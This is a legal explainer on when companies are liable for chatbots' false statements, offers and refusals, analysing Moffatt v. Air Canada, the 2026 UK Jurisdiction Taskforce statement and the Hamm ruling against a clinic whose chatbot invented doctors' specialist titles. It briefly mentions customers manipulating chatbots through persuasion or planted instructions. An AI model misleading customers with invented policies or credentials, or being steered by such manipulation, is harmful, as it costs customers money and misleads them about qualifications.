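# Liability for promises and decisions made by customer-facing chatbots

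## What can a customer-facing chatbot commit a company to?

A customer-facing chatbot is software that talks with customers on a company's behalf, by text or voice. Banks, airlines, shops and insurers use them to answer questions about prices and policies, take bookings and, more recently, grant or refuse refunds. Some of the answers are wrong, and a customer may buy a ticket or give up a claim because of one before anyone notices the error. The dispute is then about whether the company is responsible for a statement that no employee wrote.

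Blaming the software does not help the operator, the business that puts the chatbot in front of its customers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that an AI system has no legal personality and can neither owe duties nor bear liability, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). A customer with a grievance therefore needs the law to treat what the chatbot said or did as the statement or act of a person or company, a step called attribution. For false statements, the taskforce asks whether a person or company adopted or authorised the chatbot's words, or held them out as its own. If attribution succeeds, the operator may have to compensate a loss, honour a price or pay a fine, depending on what the chatbot produced and which branch of law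 the customer or a regulator invokes.

### Three kinds of system

The scripted chatbot is the oldest kind. *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes how a decision tree or a list of keywords triggers one of a limited number of preset replies, and the customer often has to choose from a menu. Somebody wrote every sentence that such a system can display. It fails mostly by not recognising what a customer wants. A person who disputes a charge without using the expected words may get the same help page repeatedly, which the CFPB calls a "doom loop".

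In the second kind, a language model answers from the company's documents. A language model is a program that has learned word patterns from very large amounts of text and predicts what text should follow a question. On its own, it can't reliably state a particular shop's returns policy, so operators connect it to a collection of their own documents. When a customer asks a question, software searches the collection for matching passages, and the model composes a reply from the question and those passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The reply is new text each time, and usually nobody at the company sees it before the customer does.

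The third kind is the AI agent, which can take actions as well as produce text. It has access to the operator's order, booking or payment systems, so it can issue a refund or move a passenger to another flight. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says that AI agents perceive their environment, decide and act, while older automation follows predefined rules and today's chatbots mainly generate responses. The CMA found that businesses already use agents to process refunds and handle service requests, though mostly within tight limits and with frequent escalation to staff.

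Scripted systems can move money too. The CFPB's examples include a rule-based assistant at U.S. Bank that transfers funds between accounts when the customer tells it to. In an AI agent, however, the model selects the action, and no one has listed in advance every situation in which it will do so. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Mark Riedl and Deven Desai of the Georgia Institute of Technology argue that the harm a text-only system can do is limited because a human still has to read the output and act on it, a step that an agent leaves out.

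The technical term "AI agent" is easily confused with the legal term "agent", which means a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. Software does not agree to anything, and Riedl and Desai point out that the penalties that discipline a human agent do not affect it. Calling software an "AI agent" does not determine how far the law of agency applies.

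### How widely companies use them

Few official statistics cover chatbots separately. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) comes closest to a count. In the second quarter of 2026, 19.2% of Canadian businesses reported using AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months, and 28.2% of those had used virtual agents or chatbots. That works out to about 5.4% of all businesses, up from about 3% a year earlier. The same calculation gives about 14% for businesses with 100 or more employees.

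These numbers are rough. The survey counts chatbots for staff as well as those for customers, which inflates the figure, but some owners may not think of a scripted menu as AI, which would deflate it. A survey for Canada's Privacy Commissioner produced a lower figure. The Western Standard reported that 16% of businesses used AI and that 15% of those used it for customer service applications such as chatbots, or about 2.4% of all businesses. Official figures for the United States and the United Kingdom cover AI in general. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at 19.8% of businesses, and at around 14% in retail. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 18% of businesses with ten or more employees used large language models in June 2026.

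Customers use chatbots far more often than a 5% share of businesses would suggest, because large companies have most of the customers. The CFPB reported that the ten largest US commercial banks all had chatbots, and that about 37% of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 3,566 customers and found their use of company chatbots statistically unchanged from 2022. They were about three times as likely to take a service problem to a third-party AI tool. A wrong answer from one of those tools about a shop's returns policy raises a different question, since the shop did not provide the tool. Gartner also observed that many company chatbots still mainly answer questions, while customers increasingly expect them to carry out tasks. If companies meet that demand, more disputes will concern chatbots' actions.

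### Four kinds of output

For legal purposes it helps to sort what comes out of a chatbot by what it does to the customer's position.

| Kind of output | Invented example | What a dispute usually turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of fact or policy | "You can return opened headphones within 60 days." | Whether it was true, and what the customer did because of it |
| Offer or promise | "Order today and the washing machine is yours for $400." | Whether the company must honour it |
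| Executed action | "I have refunded $85 to your card." | Whether the company can reverse it |
| Refusal or other decision | "We cannot accept your claim because the warranty ended in March." | Whether the customer was entitled to it all along |

When a chatbot states a company's policy, anyone can compare the statement with the policy itself, whereas a promise binds the company, if at all, because the chatbot made it. A message can often be read either way. For example, "You will get 20% back if you write to us after the trip" could equally describe an airline's rules or make a promise to this passenger, and a careful lawyer would argue both.

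When a chatbot can carry out transactions, what it tells the customer is separate from what it does. The company can pay out money without the chat mentioning it, and the chat can announce a transaction that never happens. In one complaint to the CFPB, a customer reported that their bank's chat service had said a dispute would be opened and a conditional credit would arrive within 48 hours. The next week there was no credit and no dispute on file. A second chat gave the same assurance, and again neither followed. The complaint doesn't make clear whether a person or a program was typing.

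Refusals are easy to overlook because the company pays nothing and the customer often leaves, but they can cost the customer as much as a false promise would. A chatbot can refuse a claim without being an AI agent. If a text-only chatbot tells a customer "you are not eligible," it has, for most practical purposes, turned the claim down.

### Why outputs go wrong

The best-known cause is hallucination, in which a language model states something false as if it were fact. Language models are built to predict plausible text, and the CFPB noted that their underlying statistical methods are poorly suited to distinguishing correct data from incorrect data. If the company's documents don't cover refunds for a cancelled connection, for example, the model may produce a rule that sounds like the rest of the policy but isn't in it.

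Giving the model documents to work from reduces this problem, but the documents may be out of date or contradict each other. A company that raised its baggage fees in March may still have last year's page among them. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents a test modelled on this situation in business research, in which each question comes with one correct document and several that are false, outdated or irrelevant. The paper's method, which contrasts the sources with one another, beat the usual practice of giving the model everything at once, and its gains were especially large on this test. That suggests the usual practice leaves a good deal of error when documents conflict, though the questions did not come from customer service.

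Sometimes the documents are right but the chatbot misreads the customer's data, for example by mixing up two orders or counting the return period from the wrong date. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a refund agent that does not always consider the business's extended returns policy when deciding whether a customer can get a refund.

The last cause is manipulation, in which someone uses persuasion, false facts or planted instructions to steer a chatbot into an output its operator did not intend. A familiar example is a customer who talks a chatbot into a discount. The company can then argue that the person who wants to rely on the output helped cause it, an argument it can't make against a customer who asked an honest question.

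Customers cannot tell from the chat window whether a wrong answer came from an outdated page or a hallucination, but a court deciding whether the operator took reasonable care may well want to know. Somebody could have deleted the outdated page. A hallucination involves no single mistake like that, so the court would look at how the operator tested and monitored the system.

### The four parties

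The customer deals with the operator and usually knows of no other company involved. Often a second firm, the vendor, builds or supplies the chatbot, and a third, the model developer, trained the underlying language model. According to the CFPB, Kasisto provided chatbots for JPMorgan Chase and TD Bank, and Wells Fargo ran its assistant on a Google platform. One firm can also fill several of these roles, as Capital One did when it built its own chatbot technology and trained it on real customer conversations.

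The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contracts between each party and the next to remain the main way of dividing AI risk along the supply chain, SCL reported. The customer's only contract in that chain is with the operator, so the customer normally claims against the operator. The CMA likewise tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if someone else designed or supplied the agent. Whether the operator can recover its loss from the vendor is a matter between the two of them.

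### Three legal routes and what each one yields

Under misrepresentation law, a person has a claim if they reasonably relied on a false statement and lost money as a result. The important form for chatbots is negligent misrepresentation, where the company responsible for the statement did not take reasonable care. Consumer-protection law forbids misleading commercial practices, meaning business conduct likely to deceive an average consumer into a decision they would not otherwise have made. Contract law enforces an offer that the customer has accepted, if the offer counts as the company's own.

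The same conversation can support all three, with very different results. Suppose a shop's chatbot offers a washing machine for $400 when it sells for $600 there and everywhere else. The customer accepts and pays $30 for a van to collect it, and the shop then refuses to sell at $400.

If there is a contract, courts aim to put the customer in the position they would have been in if the shop had kept the deal. The customer gets the machine for $400, or about $200 in damages to cover the extra cost of buying it elsewhere. They must show that the shop made a real offer through its chatbot, but not that the shop was careless. The shop may reply that anyone would have recognised the price as a mistake.

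Damages for misrepresentation aim to put the customer where they would have been without the false statement. They would not have hired the van, so the starting point is $30. The customer can recover more if they prove that they gave up something better because of the chatbot. For example, if they had turned down a rival's offer of $450 that has since lapsed, the loss would include another $150. A Canadian tribunal applied misrepresentation in 2024 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the best-known chatbot ruling. English law often also allows the misled party to undo a contract they entered because of the false statement. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the UK taskforce discusses negligent misrepresentation as a basis for claims over false chatbot outputs where no contract already allocates responsibility.

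A regulator acting under consumer-protection law can order the shop to stop, though its main concern is not resolving this customer's dispute over a washing machine. In the UK, the CMA warns that a business that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the consumers affected. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the CMA's new direct enforcement powers cover the conduct of AI agents as well as humans. Enforcement may bring a single customer little or nothing. It matters most when a chatbot has given ten thousand people the same wrong answer and each has lost $30, an amount none of them would sue over.

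Actions and refusals fit this scheme less well. If a chatbot issues a refund by mistake, the customer already has the money, and the company needs a legal ground to recover it. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund doesn't need a promise from the chatbot, because the right to the refund comes from the original purchase or from statute.

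## Must a company pay when its chatbot gives wrong information?

In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger $812.02 because the chatbot on its website had misdescribed the airline's refund rules. The sum is small, and the ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, binds no other court. Lawyers in Canada and England still tend to start with it when they discuss false statements by chatbots, partly because there are few other rulings, but some of what they repeat about the case is not in the decision.

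### The bereavement fare

According to Rivers (2024), the tribunal member who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that someone who had to travel at once or had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by sending in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

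The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel was complete. This contradicted the answer on the one point that mattered to Moffatt. The decision contains no finding on whether Moffatt opened the link.

Moffatt booked a one-way flight to Toronto for $794.98 (all sums in Canadian dollars) and, on November 16, a flight back for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee said whether a passenger could claim it afterwards.

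Moffatt applied for the discount on November 17, the day before the return flight. Since travel was not yet complete, at least the return fare might have qualified even under the rule on the airline's page, but the decision contains no sign that anyone raised this. Air Canada did not pay. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

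Moffatt then took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided it based on documents, without a hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada.

### The five elements

Moffatt did not name a legal ground. The tribunal treated his complaint as negligent misrepresentation and applied the test from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada decision. Under that test, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading representation, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss.

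The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it sold a service and he was its customer, and it needed only one clause to say so. Most people who ask a shop's or an airline's chatbot a question before buying something will be able to show the same kind of relationship.

Falsity was also easy to establish, because Air Canada had conceded it. The main dispute was over whose representation it was. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity theory is the tribunal's paraphrase of an argument that Air Canada never explained, though commentators often report it as something the airline said outright.

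Two legal scholars have guessed at why the argument was so thin. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email discussion among private law specialists, Daly (2024) pointed out that this tribunal generally excludes lawyers, so the airline's employee may have had no legal training. In the same discussion, Barry Allan of the University of Otago wondered whether the argument came from defamation law, where some courts have held that Google is not responsible for search results that no human has reviewed.

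The tribunal quickly rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

The tribunal addressed carelessness in a single sentence, finding that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". It then considered what customers can be expected to do, and said Air Canada had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

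For the same reason, it was reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot, even though the correct rule was one click away. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. On loss, the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare. Moffatt had looked into the discount before booking and kept asking for it for months, which supported this claim.

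### From $1,630.36 to $650.88

Moffatt asked for $880, the difference between the price of the two flights and two fares of $380. Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. The tribunal therefore drew an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would not have helped Air Canada, and accepted the $380 figure. It then added to that fare the airport charges and taxes that Moffatt would have paid even on a discounted ticket.

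| | Outbound, paid | Outbound, with discount | Return, paid | Return, with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | $695.00 | $380.00 | $681.00 | $380.00 |
| Fixed charges | $62.12 | $62.12 | $67.12 | $67.12 |
| Sales tax | $37.86 | $22.11 | $97.26 | $58.13 |
| Sum | $794.98 | $464.23 | $845.38 | $505.25 |

The tribunal found that Moffatt had paid $1,630.36, should have paid $979.48, and was owed the difference of $650.88. It made two $10 errors in reaching that figure. Moffatt had paid $1,640.36, and the discounted outbound ticket comes to $464.23, not $474.23. With both errors corrected, the award would have been $670.88. The tribunal also wrongly said that Moffatt's calculation of $880.36 was $10 too high.

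Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total order to $812.02. Air Canada wanted credit for a $200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt said they had never accepted it, and the airline could not prove that they had.

How the tribunal measured the loss matters more than the $20. Damages depend on what would have happened without the false statement. If the chatbot had given the correct rule, Moffatt might have applied for the discount before travelling and paid the lower fare. Enman-Beech (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, part of the same email discussion, described the loss as the cost of not having applied in advance. Moffatt might instead have stayed at home, which is closer to what the tribunal found. The loss is then much harder to calculate, because Moffatt did get two flights for the money.

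In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal awarded Moffatt the same amount that a contract claim based on the chatbot's words would have given him, because the discount existed and he could have had it by applying earlier. If Air Canada had offered no bereavement fare, a correct answer would have left him to choose between paying full fare and not travelling, and on ordinary principles the damages might have been small or nothing. A customer misled about a policy the chatbot invented may therefore prove every other element of the claim and still recover little, unless they can show that they gave up a better option.

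### Negligence or something stricter?

A claimant in negligence normally has to show what the defendant did carelessly. Moffatt showed that the answer was wrong, and the tribunal inferred carelessness from that without identifying anything Air Canada should have done differently. If a false answer is enough by itself, the operator pays however careful it was, which lawyers call strict liability.

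Within days of the ruling, the Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman regretted in his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that the airline had given the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The airline could have explained how it had trained and tested the system and argued that the answer, though wrong, was not negligent. Sookman expected later cases to depend on that kind of evidence.

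The evidence might not have helped in this case. An Air Canada spokesperson said the airline's chatbot dated from before generative AI became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. If so, the chatbot was probably scripted, and a person probably wrote the sentence about the 90 days. That would make the finding of negligence easy to defend, because the sentence was false and linked to the page that contradicted it, and nobody had compared the two.

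The same fact makes the ruling a weaker guide to language models. Sookman later added a note to his commentary saying that, if the spokesperson was right, the case affirms old law on programmed computers and does not show how courts will treat chatbots powered by AI. Many readers have missed this. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), a paper on how to test AI search systems, presents the episode as proof that a model working from retrieved documents can produce false information even when the documents are correct. Nothing in the tribunal's decision supports that reading. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) argues that Air Canada had a correct policy but had not tied the chatbot's output to it. That explanation holds whether or not the chatbot used a language model, and it identifies a decision that a court could call careless.

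The old law is hard to apply to language models. Sookman cites a British Columbia judge who wrote that nobody avoids liability by automating an action, and a US appeals court that in 1972 held an insurer to a policy renewal issued by its computer. The American judges reasoned that a computer operates only on the information and directions its programmers give it. That was true of the insurer's computer and is true of a scripted chatbot, but it fits poorly with a language model that composes a false sentence nobody wrote or foresaw. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) reports that many scholars, treating AI as uniquely disruptive, doubt that its developers and deployers should be liable in tort at all. The tribunal did not have to face that question, because Air Canada never told it what kind of system its chatbot was.

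A better justification for the tribunal's shortcut is that the operator holds the evidence about its own precautions. A customer can prove what a chatbot told them with a screenshot, but only the operator has records of how often it tested the chatbot, who approved the answers and whether earlier customers had complained about the same error. The tribunal held Air Canada's silence about the bereavement fare against it. It could have treated the airline's silence about its precautions the same way, though it did not say that it was doing so. On this reading, an operator can still defend itself, but it should expect to lose if it brings no evidence of care.

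It is unknown what evidence would be enough to show that a company took reasonable care with its chatbot. Suppose a retailer tests its chatbot on 5,000 real questions before launch, finds that it answers one in 500 wrongly, compared with one in 50 for its telephone staff, and corrects every error it finds. A customer who then loses money because of a remaining wrong answer is not at fault, but would struggle to name anything careless the retailer did. The retailer would have to pay under strict liability but might not under negligence. *Moffatt* gives no guidance on this because the airline did not argue that it had taken this kind of care.

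Academic reactions have been mixed. Steve Hedley, who opened the email discussion, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Kelvin Low replied that the central passage must be correct, because a company may make representations through any technology it likes, predictable or not, but should expect liability if they are false. The two views are compatible, because Low was writing about attribution, where the tribunal's reasoning is persuasive, and its reasoning is weaker on the separate question of care. St-Hilaire's *Lying Chatbot Makes Airline Liable* (2025) comments on the case in the UBC Law Review. No widely known later ruling applies or distinguishes it, and the 2026 judgment from Hamm in Germany concerns consumer-protection law.

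### The English statement of July 2026

English courts have not yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf of" a person (Enyo Law, *Liability in the Age of AI*, 2026). The nearest thing to an answer is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, published on 7 July 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, chairs it (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). Six barristers drafted the statement in consultation with academics and practitioners listed in Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*.

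The taskforce's statement is not law. The law firm Mills & Reeve quotes the taskforce's warning that nobody should rely on it for any particular circumstances. It may still carry weight in court, because English judges adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. The statement covers unintended harm, and the January 2026 draft did not address contract formation, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*.

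Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for a wrong that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. The taskforce concluded that this does not extend to AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. A company can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

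Negligence law could leave customers worse off with a chatbot than with a human clerk. If a clerk carelessly misreads the refund rules to a customer, the shop is liable however well it trained the clerk. If a well-tested chatbot makes the same mistake, there is no clerk whose carelessness the shop must answer for, so the customer has to show that the shop itself was careless. The tribunal that ruled against Air Canada avoided this result, but it reached its finding quickly and did not explain it.

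The taskforce found one area, non-delegable duties, where a company can be liable for harm from AI even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use. Whoever owes such a duty remains responsible for its performance, no matter who or what carries it out. The examples Mishcon de Reya reports are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, which are both very different from a retailer's duty to describe its returns policy accurately.

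The taskforce reached much the same conclusion as the Canadian tribunal about whose statement a chatbot's answer is, but reasoned more carefully. A company can be responsible for a false statement if it holds the chatbot out as communicating on its behalf, or if it represents, expressly or by implication, that the chatbot's statements are true. Slaughter and May report the example of a business that puts information and tools, including chatbots, on its website. The business may thereby represent that it has authorised them, and a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as made by the business or on its behalf.

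A company can also become responsible for a chatbot's output by adopting it, and whether it has done so depends on the facts. An employee who copies a chatbot's answer into a signed letter to a customer has presumably adopted it. A person who merely passes on something as AI-generated, with no knowledge or belief about whether it is right, probably has no responsibility for its accuracy. A travel agent who forwards a general-purpose chatbot's summary of visa rules and writes that she has not checked it is in a much better position than an airline whose own chatbot answers questions about its fares.

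The sharpest contrast with *Moffatt* concerns negligence. According to Slaughter and May, the taskforce suggests that a court should look for carelessness in the decisions that permitted the output, such as those about design, testing and deployment, rather than in the output itself. A false answer would therefore not settle the claim by itself, and the court would also ask whether the operator had connected the chatbot to current documents, tested it on the questions customers actually ask and restricted it on subjects where it did badly. Enyo Law says relevant records could include audit logs, model cards (documents in which a developer describes a model's abilities and limits) and testing documents.

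The Canadian tribunal had none of these before it. Even so, Moffatt would have had an argument under the English approach, because the chatbot's false answer linked to the page that contradicted it, and an ordinary check of its answers on fares would have caught the contradiction. Any customer who got the same answer after the airline noted the problem in February 2023 would have had a simple case, since failing to correct a known error is careless by any standard.

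In England, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 might spare a customer much of this work. It makes a business liable for a false statement that leads a customer into a contract with it, unless the business proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The business, which holds the evidence about the chatbot's design and testing, would have to produce it. The customer must still establish that the chatbot's statement counts as the business's own, and it is unclear what it means for a company to "believe" a sentence that no one there had read. New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* reports that Mary Young of the law firm Kingsley Napley has examined how the traditional principles of misrepresentation are difficult to apply to large language models. The taskforce was more confident that existing law can deal with such cases.

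Enman-Beech raised the more aggressive possibility of fraud. A company that disclaims all responsibility for what its chatbot tells people seems to imply that it doesn't believe the chatbot, and making statements without believing them can amount to fraud. According to Enyo Law, the taskforce accepts that a chatbot's false statements could give rise to deceit, but only if the developer or user intended the false output or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. That would exclude an ordinary operator that hopes its chatbot is right, but it might not exclude one that knows the chatbot regularly misstates refund rights and leaves it running because refunds are expensive.

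### What a warning changes

Many operators put a warning near the chat window that answers may be wrong. The tribunal that decided Moffatt's claim against Air Canada never discussed the lack of such a warning, so the decision does not support the law firm Cassels's view that a key factor in Moffatt's success was the airline's failure to disclaim the chatbot's accuracy or to stress that its written policies came first. Sookman noted only that Air Canada did not appear to rely on any website terms that might have disclaimed liability. It is unclear whether a warning would have changed the result, and the answer depends on what the warning is supposed to do.

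A general warning that a chatbot can be wrong most naturally affects whether the customer's reliance was reasonable. Sookman asked in National Magazine whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI's advice "when you know they can be unreliable", and thought the question contained many ifs. A general warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong. If it made all reliance unreasonable, the operator could invite customers to ask about refunds and never be responsible for a reply. A court is more likely to consider how prominent the warning was, along with how confident the answer sounded, how much money was at stake and how easily the customer could have checked.

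In *Moffatt*, the chatbot's answer included a link that gave Moffatt a better way to check it than most warnings do. The link did not protect Air Canada from liability, because nothing told Moffatt that the linked page was more reliable than the chatbot. A useful warning would tell customers which source prevails and when to read it, such as "The chatbot cannot confirm refund rights; only the fare rules on this page apply, so read them before you book." A general warning like "Our chatbot can make mistakes" does little. A customer who reads the more specific warning but buys a $1,600 ticket without checking the fare rules has a weaker claim than Moffatt had. The warning would help the company less if the fare rules ran to forty pages, or if the company had closed its phone line and told everyone to ask the chatbot.

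A warning can also deny that the chatbot speaks for the company. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* advises organisations to make clear that a chatbot runs on AI, that its output may be inaccurate, and that any views it expresses are not the organisation's. The last statement is believable from a chatbot that discusses the news or recommends novels, but much less so from one that answers questions about an airline's fares, because that chatbot is there to state the airline's position. The taskforce's website example supports the same conclusion.

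Courts can award partial compensation when the injured party was partly at fault, under the rule of contributory negligence. The taskforce's final statement includes a section on this rule. Its example, as reported by Mishcon de Reya, is a driver who follows an AI-planned route while knowing that it leads through serious hazards. A customer who ignores a clear and specific warning could lose part of their damages in the same way. According to Enyo Law, the taskforce thinks non-commercial users are less likely to be at fault than commercial ones, which favours consumers. The Canadian tribunal did not consider reducing damages for the customer's failure to read or heed the link.

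Unlike a warning in the chat window, terms and conditions are meant to exclude liability even when the customer's reliance was reasonable. Air Canada tried this with its tariff, the published terms on which an airline carries passengers. It described the terms in its submissions but did not produce them, and the tribunal held that it had not proved a contractual defence. Enman-Beech identified the relevant provision as rule 110D of the airline's domestic tariff and doubted that it would have worked even if the tribunal had seen it. He relied on *Tilden Rent-A-Car v. Clendenning*, in which an Ontario court refused to hold a customer to harsh small print that the rental company had not pointed out to him. Small print that contradicts what the chatbot has just told the customer may not become part of the contract.

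English consumers have stronger protection. Matthew Hoyle, a barrister in the same discussion, argued that a term letting a trader tell consumers untruths without consequence would probably be unfair under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. He added that section 50 of the Act would make a statement like the one Moffatt received a term of the contract, and that the trader cannot contract out of that section. On his reading, the customer need not prove carelessness, because the trader has broken a term. But section 50 also makes such a statement subject to anything the trader said on the same occasion that qualified it. An operator would argue that "answers may be wrong" is such a qualification. The customer would reply that it qualifies nothing in particular and is in effect an exclusion of liability. A warning about the specific answer, such as "this applies only if you ask before you fly", would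 give the operator a much stronger argument.

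## What do consumer-protection law and regulators require of chatbot statements?

Under consumer-protection law, a regulator or consumer association can act as soon as a chatbot's statement is likely to deceive an average consumer. It usually doesn't have to prove carelessness or a loss, both of which a customer must prove to win a claim for negligent misrepresentation.

The most detailed ruling so far comes from Germany. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered a beauty clinic to stop describing its two directors as medical specialists (case 4 UKl 3/25). The chatbot on the clinic's website had produced the claim, which nobody at the clinic had written.

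### Three false titles

The clinic, Aesthetify GmbH, offers minimally invasive cosmetic treatments. Its managing directors are doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, and DLA Piper (2026) describes them as social media personalities with their own reality show. Neither is a *Facharzt*, the German title for a doctor who has completed recognised specialist training and passed an examination. The clinic never claimed on its web pages that they were, but it did advertise the specialist titles of other doctors who worked or had worked there.

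According to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the chatbot received three questions on 3 April 2025. When asked whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it answered that they were. When asked which specialist title they held, it replied that both were specialists in aesthetic medicine. When asked whether they were specialists, it called them specialists in aesthetic treatments. Neither man had the surgical title, and the other two titles do not exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

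A week later the association sent a warning letter, a routine step in German consumer law. It asked Aesthetify to sign an undertaking to stop, with a penalty for any breach, and to pay a €260 fee for the letter. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once and then had it changed. The prompt, which holds the language model's standing instructions, now required a neutral answer to any question containing the word *Facharzt*, and a filter suppressed the word in the chatbot's answers. Aesthetify admitted that the statements were false and called them a regrettable technical oversight, but it neither signed the undertaking nor paid the fee, and the association sued.

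German unfair-competition law treats false information about a trader's qualifications as misleading. The association had to show that the chatbot's answers were commercial acts of Aesthetify, that they could deceive people, and that the deception could affect a consumer's decision. It did not have to show that any patient had believed the answers, and the judgment mentions no patient who did.

### Why the answers counted as the clinic's own

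Aesthetify's main defence was that the chatbot's answers were not its own conduct. It said the chatbot worked autonomously within the limits set for it and calculated its replies from statistical probabilities. Nobody steered or checked individual answers, so Aesthetify argued that no human had decided what they said. It also argued that nobody could establish whether the error came from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination of these.

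The court assumed that the chatbot worked this way but found that it made no difference. The statute defines a commercial act as a person's conduct for the benefit of a business, and the judges read "conduct" broadly, to include the use of technical means. They relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about software that generated contracts from what the customer typed in. No human took part in producing any particular contract, but the Federal Court still treated each one as an act of the company behind the software.

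The judges acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because the contract generator assembled blocks of text that people had written beforehand, whereas the chatbot may have composed its own sentences. They thought this irrelevant because both programs handled the individual request without human involvement. The difference matters more than they allowed, because a company can have a lawyer review every block of prewritten text before launch but can't review in advance everything a language model will tell customers.

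The court's stronger reason was that Aesthetify controlled the chatbot. Aesthetify ran it, decided what it was for and could give it specific instructions. After the association complained, Aesthetify easily got the chatbot to stop making false claims about specialist titles, which the court took as evidence that Aesthetify had decisive influence over how the chatbot communicated. The court concluded that the chatbot was merely a technical means that Aesthetify used to talk to potential patients. It did not matter that no outsider could trace how the model reached an answer, because Aesthetify and its IT contractor had chosen to deploy it in that form.

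The court inferred more from the repair than it proves. Blocking a word is easy once a complaint has identified it, but that does not show that Aesthetify could have prevented every false answer. The fix was also crude, because if the filter works as the judgment describes, the chatbot can no longer tell a patient that one of the clinic's other doctors is a specialist, even when that is true. To attribute the chatbot's statements to the operator, however, the court needed only to find that the operator decides which subjects the chatbot may discuss and can block them.

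The ruling gives operators no reason to delay a repair, though they may worry that it punishes a quick one. If Aesthetify had left the chatbot running after the letter arrived, it would have been knowingly misleading patients.

### The contractor and the correct documents

Aesthetify also argued that the court should apply the rules on liability for other people's wrongs. Under German law, an online marketplace operator must take reasonable steps against unlawful conduct by its traders but is not liable for everything they do. Aesthetify had a respectable case under those rules. It said that an outside firm, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot using only the clinic's own material, such as web pages and frequently asked questions. Both sides agreed that this material contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications. Aesthetify argued that a careful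 business would therefore have had no reason to expect trouble.

The court replied that a chatbot is not a third party. A trader on a marketplace is a separate person who can break the law, and the marketplace must guard against that. Here the only infringement was Aesthetify's own. Hiring a contractor did not excuse Aesthetify either, because the statute makes a business responsible for those who act on its behalf.

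Aesthetify also cited a 2013 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice made liability for Google's autocomplete suggestions depend on a breach of a duty to check. The Hamm judges said that the decision concerned personality rights and a form of indirect liability that German courts no longer use in unfair-competition cases.

The result is stricter than the English approach to negligence, under which a court would examine how the operator designed and tested the chatbot. In Hamm, the clinic had to stop making the false statement even though its source documents were correct and it had used a professional supplier. This strictness is easier to justify for an order to stop than for damages, because the order only prevents the business from repeating a false statement.

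### If care had mattered

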